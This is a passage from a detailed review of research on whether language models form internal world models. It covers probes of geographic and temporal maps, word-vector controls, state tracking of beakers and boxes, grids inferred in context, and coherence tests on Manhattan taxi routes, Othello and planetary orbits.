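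These edits show that neurons related to place and date influence some of the model's output. They are much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, in which researchers changed a particular square and checked the new list of legal moves. Gurnee and Tegmark did not move a city on the model's map and check whether the model's answers about its distance from other cities, its neighbours and its time zone changed to match. A neuron that makes "Europe" more likely could encode that a place is in Europe rather than its position. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations underlie a fuller causal model.

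### Colours, directions and objects on a table

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) had asked a similar question about colour perception. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, they compared how language models represent colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. According to *Two Shades of Color Analysis in Language Models*, by the translation company RWS, they placed 18 colour words in CIELAB using the names people gave to 330 colour chips, and the spacing of the words inside the models could be similar to their spacing in CIELAB. RWS contrasts this with another 2021 study, by Paik and colleagues, which suggested that text-only models do not represent the true colours of objects. The two findings are compatible, since a model could place "orange" between "red" and "yellow" and still be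 wrong about the colour of a particular fruit.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested behaviour instead of activations. They showed a model what "left" means using a small grid world written out as text, then tested whether it could use "right" in a similar grid. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, applied several concepts that the examples had not covered. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a model may learn from text alone how such concepts relate to each other, so that a few examples are enough to connect them to something outside language. The results for held-out countries are consistent with this, since the relative arrangement of places also carried over to new cases better than their absolute positions did.

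Unlike these three studies, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing a spatial representation changes a model's output about where things are. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence contains the word for the relation.

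Tehenan and colleagues expected the directions for "left" and "right" to be opposite, and the direction for "above and left" to be roughly the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96 in layer 24, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After they projected the directions onto the three dimensions that captured most of the variation among them, all three pairs scored above 0.97. For diagonals in a plane, the average similarity between the combined direction and the sum of its parts rose from 0.40 to 0.99. Some of this regularity may come from the projection, which discards whatever does not fit in three dimensions.

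Tehenan and colleagues then added the direction for one relation to the activations at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched that relation in 74.3% of 600 trials. The rate was 100% for above, below and left, 79% for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it takes several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind" did so much worse. The test also cannot show whether steering changed the object's position in the model's representation or only made a word more likely. A better test would describe a book to the left of the cup, steer the cup from above the table to below it, and ask where the book is relative to the table.

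### Maps that word counts already contain

Newspapers mention Lyon alongside Marseille more often than alongside Osaka, so a program that only counts which words occur close together will give nearby cities similar counts. Years before Llama 2, researchers had used such counts to recover the rough positions of real cities, and of places in Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark cite this work but point out that it covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Li and colleagues say Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work before it counts as a *learned* world model rather than structure already present in the data.

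The appropriate control is to run the same probe on static word vectors, which contain only word associations. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. A name such as "Los Angeles" gets the average of its words' lists, and no network processes it.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this control on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of world places and historical figures, keeping their split into training and test names. Barenholtz used two standard sets of static word vectors, GloVe and Word2Vec, and also Wikipedia2Vec. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so places or people with the same name do not share a vector. The table compares the three sets on the test names that have an article vector in Wikipedia2Vec.

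| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | $R^2$, year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
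| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's $R^2$ on places and come very close to Llama 2's on dates. Simple word associations are therefore enough to produce much of what Gurnee and Tegmark found. But Pythia's median error on places is less than half that of the article vectors, so its map is more accurate despite the equal $R^2$. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also had two advantages. Each vector was already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place list.

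Barenholtz also measured how well a place's country alone predicts its location. A predictor that always gives the average position of the places in the true country reaches an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than the probe on Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country features was therefore well founded, because a score of 0.9 on this list is possible without information about where a place lies within its country. Within countries, the probe on Llama 2 ordered places poorly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The correlations for GloVe were close to zero.

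However, those correlations understate what Llama 2 encodes. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything a linear function could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. Sorting places by country could not help this probe, and its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama 2 has some information about position within countries that static vectors do not account for, though richer word statistics might.

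Leaving out a country is also an easier test than it appears, because the probe is still trained on neighbouring countries, which share vocabulary with the missing one. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every representation did worse than guessing the average position. Llama 2's median error for longitudes in the Americas was about 150 degrees. For dates, the static vectors also did worse than guessing the average when a long period was missing, but Pythia and Llama 2 did slightly better than the average, with $R^2$ of 0.11 and 0.19.

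New claims about maps and timelines need the same control. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) use the lists of numbers that commercial models return to represent whole texts, without training a probe or accessing a model's internals. They subtract the lists for some late texts from those for some early ones and rank all the other texts along the resulting direction. They report that this puts State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. But addresses from different years discuss different people and events, so word counts might order them too.

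### Deriving the map from the text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, go further than a control and derive the shape of such maps mathematically. They start from a table with an entry for every pair of words $i$ and $j$, approximately

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each word on its own. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would produce. Methods such as Word2Vec, as earlier work by Karkada and others showed, learn the leading eigenvectors of a table very close to this one. These are the patterns across the vocabulary that account for most of the table.

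They then assume that, for words on a common scale, the entry depends only on the distance between them. December and January, for example, have the same entry as June and July. In a 12-by-12 table of the months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair completes one cycle a year, so month number $m$ has coordinates proportional to

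$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

and the months lie on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Researchers had already found this circle inside language models. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve, and places give waves that spread across a map. Karkada and colleagues found roughly the predicted patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors and in a language model's activations. A linear probe can read off a year or a latitude because a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line.

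This may also explain why probes fail on a continent left out of their training data. If the map consists of waves, a sum of them that approximates a straight line over Europe, Africa and Asia may not stay straight across the Atlantic. In that case, the failure is weak evidence against a map, though it shows that the map's coordinates are not simply latitude and longitude.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted from their table every entry for a pair of months. The vectors they computed from the rest still put the months in a circle, in the right order. The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. A handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order, while number words did not help. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects how often many words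 appear. On this account, a method that compresses word counts represents a real feature of the world that produced them.

### Whether an inherited map counts

Even if all of this is right, a compressed map inherited from text is arguably still a map. Li and colleagues' criterion compares a network's activations with its input, and in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment the input was only a name. The letters of "Los Angeles" do not contain a latitude, so the model must have learned that information in training, just as the information in GloVe was computed from billions of words. Barenholtz's control therefore shows that a model can learn a rough map by very simple means, not that it has no map. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding cannot settle whether language models have internal models of the world.

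A language model can store the position of Los Angeles, which is the same in every text, but Othello-GPT has to compute a board that changes with every move. By Andreas's standard, a stored map still counts as a world model if it helps to answer questions that nobody wrote down in advance. Psychologists ask for something similar of a *cognitive map*, which *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) describes as a format that encodes positions and allows flexible use of them.

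A map decoded from a language model's activations is better evidence of a world model if the model uses the map. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might decode the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. There is better evidence that language models use some of the structures found in them. Karkada and colleagues cite work showing that models use wave-like representations in modular addition, the kind of arithmetic needed to name the month that comes five months after November, and that they use a similar curve to decide where to break a line of text. The evidence for geography is much thinner. It consists of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on a few neurons and Tehenan and colleagues' steering of objects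 within a single prompt.

Even a map that the model uses is static, so it can help answer where things are but not what will happen when someone acts. Gurnee and Tegmark say that representations of space and time are not "a dynamic causal world model in their own right". For example, the coordinates of two street corners in Manhattan do not show whether a taxi can drive straight from one to the other. Tehenan and colleagues also leave movement out of their definition. A model that represents a cup as above a table has the information to locate the cup, but to predict where it will be after someone pulls the table away, the model must also represent that unsupported cups fall.

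## Keeping track of a situation described in the prompt

Unlike the position of a city, many facts in a story or recipe are true only in that text, and only until something changes them. Suppose a prompt describes three beakers of coloured liquid, then tells someone to drain beaker 2, pour beaker 3 into beaker 1, and pour beaker 1 into beaker 2. A reader has to follow the contents through each step to work out which beakers are empty at the end.

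| Step | Beaker 1 | Beaker 2 | Beaker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 green | 2 red | 3 red |
| Drain beaker 2 | 1 green | empty | 3 red |
| Pour beaker 3 into beaker 1 | 1 green, 3 red | empty | empty |
| Pour beaker 1 into beaker 2 | empty | 1 green, 3 red | empty |

Beakers 1 and 3 end up empty, although the text never says so, and the only beaker that anyone drained now holds all the liquid. The order also matters, since swapping the two pourings would leave beaker 1 with three units of red. Researchers call following such changes *state tracking*, or *entity tracking* when it involves the people and objects in a text. Othello-GPT tracks the state of one board, but a general language model has to track beakers that appear only in the prompt.

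### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether the activations of two language models, T5 and BART, record changes in a described situation. Each model has an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions, and a decoder, which then writes the continuation. The encoder's activations for the opening description of a beaker can therefore reflect what happens to it later in the text.

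The researchers used texts from Alchemy and TextWorld. Alchemy contains human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the contents of seven beakers. TextWorld generates text adventure games with keys, chests and locked doors. The researchers trained the models further to predict the next instruction in Alchemy, or the next move and the game's response in TextWorld, but never to output the state of the beakers or the game. For Alchemy, they then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's current contents from the activations of the words that first described that beaker.

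On T5, the probe was correct for 75.5% of beakers in Alchemy and 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld. It got the whole situation right much less often, 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld. Always answering that a beaker still held its original contents would have been correct for 62.7% of beakers. The probe scored about the same (62.8%) on a network trained only on Alchemy, but it reached 74.1% on a T5 with no training on Alchemy. Most of what the probe found therefore came from T5's general training on text.

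To test whether the models use this record, the group wrote pairs of texts that began with the same description. One text ended by draining beaker 1, for example, and the other by draining beaker 2. They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced the first text's activations for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second text. The combined activations match no text that the encoder read, but they should represent both beakers as empty. If the decoder uses the record, it should stop generating instructions to pour, drain or mix the contents of either beaker.

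After this edit, T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time. With the unedited activations, the figure was 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second. For BART, it was 57.7% with the edit, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% without it. Both models therefore depend on the record for each beaker when they generate the next instruction.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that the probe's correct answers in Alchemy came almost entirely from easy cases. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so in 62.7% of cases the probed beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had started with some liquid and was now empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but only 3.1% of the rest,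 where the answer depends on combining the original contents with later changes.

This criticism also limits what the edit can show, because each beaker in that test was emptied by a single drain instruction, which is one of the easy cases. The edit is good evidence that T5 and BART use a record of which beakers are empty, but not that they can follow a liquid through two pourings.

### Seven boxes

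Kim and Schuster designed a test without these shortcuts. The prompt distributes everyday objects among seven boxes. Up to 12 operations then put objects into boxes, take them out or move them from one box to another, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No operation empties a box outright, so the model can't get the answer from a single phrase, and patterns in ordinary text don't indicate which object is in which box. They scored boxes whose contents had changed and boxes whose contents had not separately, and compared the models with a baseline that guesses among the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

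Flan-T5 and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could not track the changes, but the GPT-3.5 models could. Kim and Schuster attributed the difference to the large amount of computer code in GPT-3.5's training data. OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so other differences might have explained the result. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later supported Kim and Schuster's explanation with open models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families. Training on code may help because the next line of a program often depends on the current values of its variables. Kim and Schuster also found that T5 could learn the box task from direct training, even for objects that did not appear in that training.

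Tests that use boxes may make entity tracking look harder to acquire than it is. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that such tests are more like running a program than understanding a story, and uses natural narratives instead. It reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities in these narratives, and that larger models do better, eventually becoming more accurate than people on the same test. Both people and models became less accurate as the situations became more complex. The test measures only the models' answers, which a model could reach in quite different ways.

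### Updating a record or searching the text

A model might update a record of every box as it reads, or it might wait for a question and then work out the answer from the text. The first method is difficult for a network with a fixed number of layers, because a long text can contain more changes than the network has layers.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied a simpler version of the problem, in which items only change places. Suppose three cups stand in the order A, B, C and someone repeatedly swaps two of them. A network can merge each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge pairs of those rearrangements, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of merging instead of eight separate updates.

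Li, Guo and Andreas also describe a two-stage method. The network first computes whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which does not depend on the order of the swaps and takes a fixed number of layers. If the number is even, the only possible arrangements are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the network finds the right one by merging. To tell the methods apart, the researchers copied activations between runs on different inputs and measured how much of the model's accuracy this restored. If a network uses the two-stage method, the copying should restore about half its accuracy in one region of the network and all of it in another.

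That work used small networks trained for the purpose. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, instead tested three general models (Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B) on Kim and Schuster's box task without further training. They placed probes on the last token before the answer, such as the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". Some probes predicted which box a given object was in, and others predicted only whether the object was in the box being asked about.

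For objects mentioned in the prompt, the probes on CodeLlama identified the right box less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). They were right nearly 90% of the time about whether an object was in the box in question (chance is 50%). So at the end of the prompt, CodeLlama represents the contents of the box in question but not of all seven boxes. Tang and colleagues found no partial records at the sentences that describe each change, and no earlier states of the box in earlier layers. They conclude that the models collect the relevant facts in parallel once they reach the question.

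The models collect these facts by passing pointers. For a box whose contents never change, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. When the prompt first describes the box, components in the early layers record the object's position in the list at the token for the box's number.
2. When the same number appears in the question, components in the middle layers look back at its earlier mention and copy the position.
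3. Other components pass the position to the last token.
4. Components in later layers use it to find the object and raise its probability as the next word.

The middle layers therefore pass on something like "the second object" instead of "peach". Nikhil Prakash and colleagues called this kind of retrieval a *lookback* in a 2025 study of how models track the beliefs of characters in a story. That task needs a separate record for each character, because one may still believe a cup is full when it is empty. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama uses similar pointers for objects that someone later puts into a box.

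Models handle removal differently, by attaching a mark to the removed object's name that makes the object a less likely answer to questions about any box. In Kim and Schuster's data each object exists only once, so this never causes an error. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts in which it does cause errors, and the percentages show how often a model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Question | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
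|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in box 3, and someone is told to remove the hat from box 0 | What is in box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and someone removes the one in box 0 | What is in box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from box 1, then puts it in box 0 | What is in box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at a single layer brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the hat and pill failures. It worked less often for the peach (24% for CodeLlama and 50% for Llama), probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

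CodeLlama had the information it needed to avoid these errors. A probe on the box number in the removal sentence could detect that the object had left that box. But erasing this information did not make the model answer as if the object were still there, whereas erasing the mark on the object's name did. So the model relied on that cruder mark, not the accurate record. Tang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 that answered without writing out their reasoning, so newer systems may not make the same errors.

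### A grid hidden in a list of words

The prompts about boxes state where everything is, but Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could infer a layout that the prompt never describes. They assigned common, unrelated words to the points of a grid, took a random walk across it, and wrote down the word at each point. The prompt contained only this list of words. When the walk was long enough, the model's activations for the words mirrored the grid, and words at neighbouring points had similar activations whatever their usual meanings.

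Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2, all open-weight models. They averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences and measured how close neighbours were to each other, compared with all pairs of words:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

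Here $h_i$ is the average for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words lie on a line and each has a single activation. If the activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order along the line, $E$ is 3/20. If they are 2, 4, 1 and 3, $E$ is 17/20. In the models, $E$ generally fell as the walk got longer.

The grid can be decoded from the models' activations, but this is weak evidence of a world model. Words that are neighbours on the grid also appear next to each other in the list, so a network that only mixed each word's activations with those of the previous word might produce a similar pattern. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether the models could use the grid. They call a representation inert only in a particular context, since the model might still use it in another.

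In their first experiment, a model had to continue the walk with a word that neighbored the last one on the grid. It usually gave a valid word when the walk was at the start of its own reply, so that it only had to carry on. But it did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and it had to answer at the start of its reply, only a few formatting tokens later. The activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases, and a longer walk did not help. Even the valid answers don't establish that the model used the grid, because it could have picked a word that had appeared next to the current one earlier in the walk.

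The second experiment required more than copying. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The four models got about 40% right on a 4-by-4 grid, barely better than guessing, and mostly did worse on larger layouts. For a one-step rule, randomly picking a word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33%. For the two-step rule, the six example pairs and the question leave only three of the 16 words, so choosing among them at random would also score 33%.

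To check whether the models had simply failed to work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues gave them the layout, with coordinates for every word. Some models then scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so their difficulty was mainly in using a layout they had to infer. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations matched the grid less closely in the example pairs than in the walk, as if the grid had not carried over to the part of the prompt where the model needed it.

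Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that write out long chains of thought before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These did much better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the layout. When given only the walk and asked to describe its structure, they usually identified a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, but not always, even with lenient marking. Written reasoning may make up for some of what the hidden activations fail to provide. Limiting it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but removing it sometimes raised those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

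### Examples from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues' experiment with fruit names, described earlier, started from this failure and tested whether a prompt could get a model to use the grid. They placed up to 32 complete examples before the question, each with its own walk, its own assignment of fruits to points, and the correct answer for a move of two steps. Because the fruits were in different places each time, the model could not copy the layout from an example. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. It rose even when the examples came from layouts of a different shape, such as a grid of triangles.

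The examples changed how the activations encoded the grid but did not make it easier to decode. A probe trained on prompts with examples failed to read the grid from prompts without them. With examples, the activations in the question's rule pairs also matched the grid more closely, which Lepori and colleagues had found lacking. The model also attended more to the walk when it produced its answer.

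To test whether the models used the grid more, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that encoded it from the activations at every layer. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. They measured the damage as the drop in the log probability of the correct answer. The results for the smallest Qwen3 model on a 4-by-4 grid were as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Erasing the grid | Erasing random directions |
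|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |

Erasing the grid did slightly less damage with the examples than without them. It did more damage only relative to the random erasure, which became much less harmful. This relative damage rose in all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five layouts, and the rise was statistically significant in 12. But the absolute damage from erasing the grid rose in only eight of them. This is evidence that the models depend more on the grid when they have examples, but it is less direct than the evidence from the Othello edits, where changing a disc led to a predictable new set of legal moves.

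Much of the gain in accuracy also came from elimination. The examples seem to teach a model that the answer is a word that hasn't yet appeared in the rule pairs, which leaves three candidates on the 4-by-4 grid. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroyed the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Elimination alone can't explain the models' accuracy, since they chose correctly among the three candidates more often than expected by chance.

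The clearest behavioural evidence comes from three models whose internals the researchers could not inspect. They tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus with settings meant to prevent written reasoning. With 32 examples, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right, and shuffling the walk clearly lowered all three models' accuracy. The models must therefore get useful information about the layout from the walk, but nobody has shown that they store it in the form that the probes found in smaller models.

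Whether a model uses a state it represents therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. The same grid, equally easy to decode, can contribute little to an answer after one prompt and more after another. A general language model may build a representation in one part of a prompt without using it in another. A successful probe is weak evidence about what the model will do with a state, and a model that fails one task may still represent the state.

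## Tests of whether a learned model is coherent

High accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a model is coherent, because a network may be right for reasons that hold only in its training data. Mitchell gives two examples in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. One network, trained to recognise malignant skin lesions, treated a ruler in the photo as a sign of malignancy, because the malignant lesions in its training photos were more likely to have a ruler beside them. Another played the Atari game Breakout well until researchers shifted the paddle vertically by a few pixels. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the crucial question is often whether high performance will carry over to inputs unlike those in the test.

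### Nearly perfect predictions without a board

Many experiments on games count how often a network's top prediction is a legal move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a simplified Connect-4 to show that a model can score well on this test without any information about the board. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

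They also prove that a network has recovered the rules if its set of possible next moves is exactly right in every state. The Connect-4 program shows that a network that is almost always right may not have recovered them. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and many of the same sequences of moves after that.

### The same place, the same continuations

Vafa and colleagues look for such differences using a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the 1950s. It covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations. For any two different states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

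Here is a town with four junctions and three two-way streets. North is at the top.

```
A --- B
      |
C --- D
```

One car starts at A and drives east, then south. Another starts at C and drives east. Both are now at D, where "north, west" is legal and "south" is not. Suppose a network has learned from many routes starting at A that a car can turn south if its only move so far was east. If it applies this rule to the car from C, it will make a *compression* error, accepting different continuations for two cars at the same junction.

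A *distinction* error is the opposite. East is the only legal turn from both A and C, so a network that confuses the two junctions will predict the next turn correctly at both. The difference appears one turn later, because "east, south" is legal from A but not from C.

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. To measure compression, they choose a state and two histories that lead to it. They sample 30 continuations from the network after the first history, and the pair fails if the network rejects any of them after the second.

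To measure distinction, they choose two different states with histories $s_1$ and $s_2$. Let $B$ be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last turn, such as "east, south" for A and C. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network accepts after history $s$. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

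is the share of real differences that the network respects. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's behaviour that are real.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to networks trained on taxi routes. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learns to predict the next direction without seeing the map. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points. A second trained on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks.

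All three networks did well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for pairs of origins and destinations that were not in the training data. The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The other scores were as follows, where 1 is perfect.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
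|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could find the car's position in networks that usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. The network trained on random walks had a compression score of 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues looked only at the next turn, but 0.50 when they looked at longer continuations.

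Some of these failures can be explained without an incoherent map. The histories in the compression test came from random walks, which are very different from the direct routes that the first two networks trained on. A network trained on direct routes should also give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, which can lower recall even if its map is right. The results also depend on the 1% threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall, much closer to the scores of a coherent map. At 0.0001%, its compression score reached 0.99 but its recall fell to 0.11. The other two networks did poorly on distinction at every threshold.

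The group then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They fixed the junctions in their real places, sampled 6,400 routes between random pairs of junctions, and followed each route along the real streets. Wherever a route took a turn that doesn't exist, they added the false street that let the route continue legally for longest. They limited the length of a street and the number of streets at a junction. The random-walk network's map had streets that crossed over other streets, and one labelled northwest that ran east. With the limits at their strictest, the procedure could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes on the map.

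A network with an accurate internal map could still produce a messy reconstructed map if it made a few random errors when writing out routes. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and corrupted as many of them as the network had got wrong. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes are not random slips.

The detour test is the most practical. As a network generated a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its next turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

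| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

This test doesn't depend on a probability threshold or penalise a network for preferring short routes, but the first two networks still failed it. The random-walk network's training data included cars in many unusual places on the way to many destinations, and its performance hardly changed until most of its turns were forced. It also had more training data than the others. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since the second network also had 1.5 billion parameters and was as fragile as the first, which had 89 million.

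Two later groups changed the training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used networks with 88 million parameters and 48 layers, compared with 12 layers in Vafa's smallest network, and found that depth helped substantially while width hardly mattered. It also changed the test routes so that none required planning further ahead than the training routes had, because a network with a good map might still fail on a very long route. Depth can't be the only factor, though, since Vafa's random-walk network also had 48 layers.

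Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict several steps ahead instead of one. This leads the networks to represent histories with the same future more similarly, as compression requires, but it can also create streets that don't exist. In a toy version with only two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, training two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D that appeared in neither route. They therefore added a penalty that ties each prediction to the network's own later states, and they report that it produced more legal routes and was more robust on the Manhattan task.

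### Othello and seating puzzles

On the same measures, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. So a network that probably computes the board with many fallible local rules can still behave almost coherently. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when 10% of its moves were replaced. Good players avoid most legal positions, so their games leave much of the domain uncovered, as shortest routes do in Manhattan.

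Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats. A state is the set of seatings that are still possible. "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" leave the same two seatings possible, so any further statement is consistent with both statements or with neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements determined everyone's seat, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53, from a version of Qwen 1.5.

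The compression score is harsh because the researchers tried up to five further statements on each pair and failed the pair if the model's verdicts differed on any of them. If a model judged one statement in six wrongly, at random, its two verdicts would agree on a given statement about 72% of the time, but on all five only 20% of the time. That error rate would be enough to produce GPT-4's score. It is high for a puzzle with six possible seatings, but making that many errors is different from having no model of the seats at all.

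### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network may be coherent on the task it was trained on and useless on a related one. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the motion of cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict planetary positions had learned something like Newton's laws.

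Their test relies on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some ways of extrapolating from limited data over others. Many rules fit any small set of examples. A network that has learned a particular world model should, after a little training on a new task, extrapolate with rules that depend on the state in that model. The researchers therefore train copies of the network on many tiny made-up tasks and check how the copies treat inputs that the tasks did not cover.

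They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions over time. It predicted the positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

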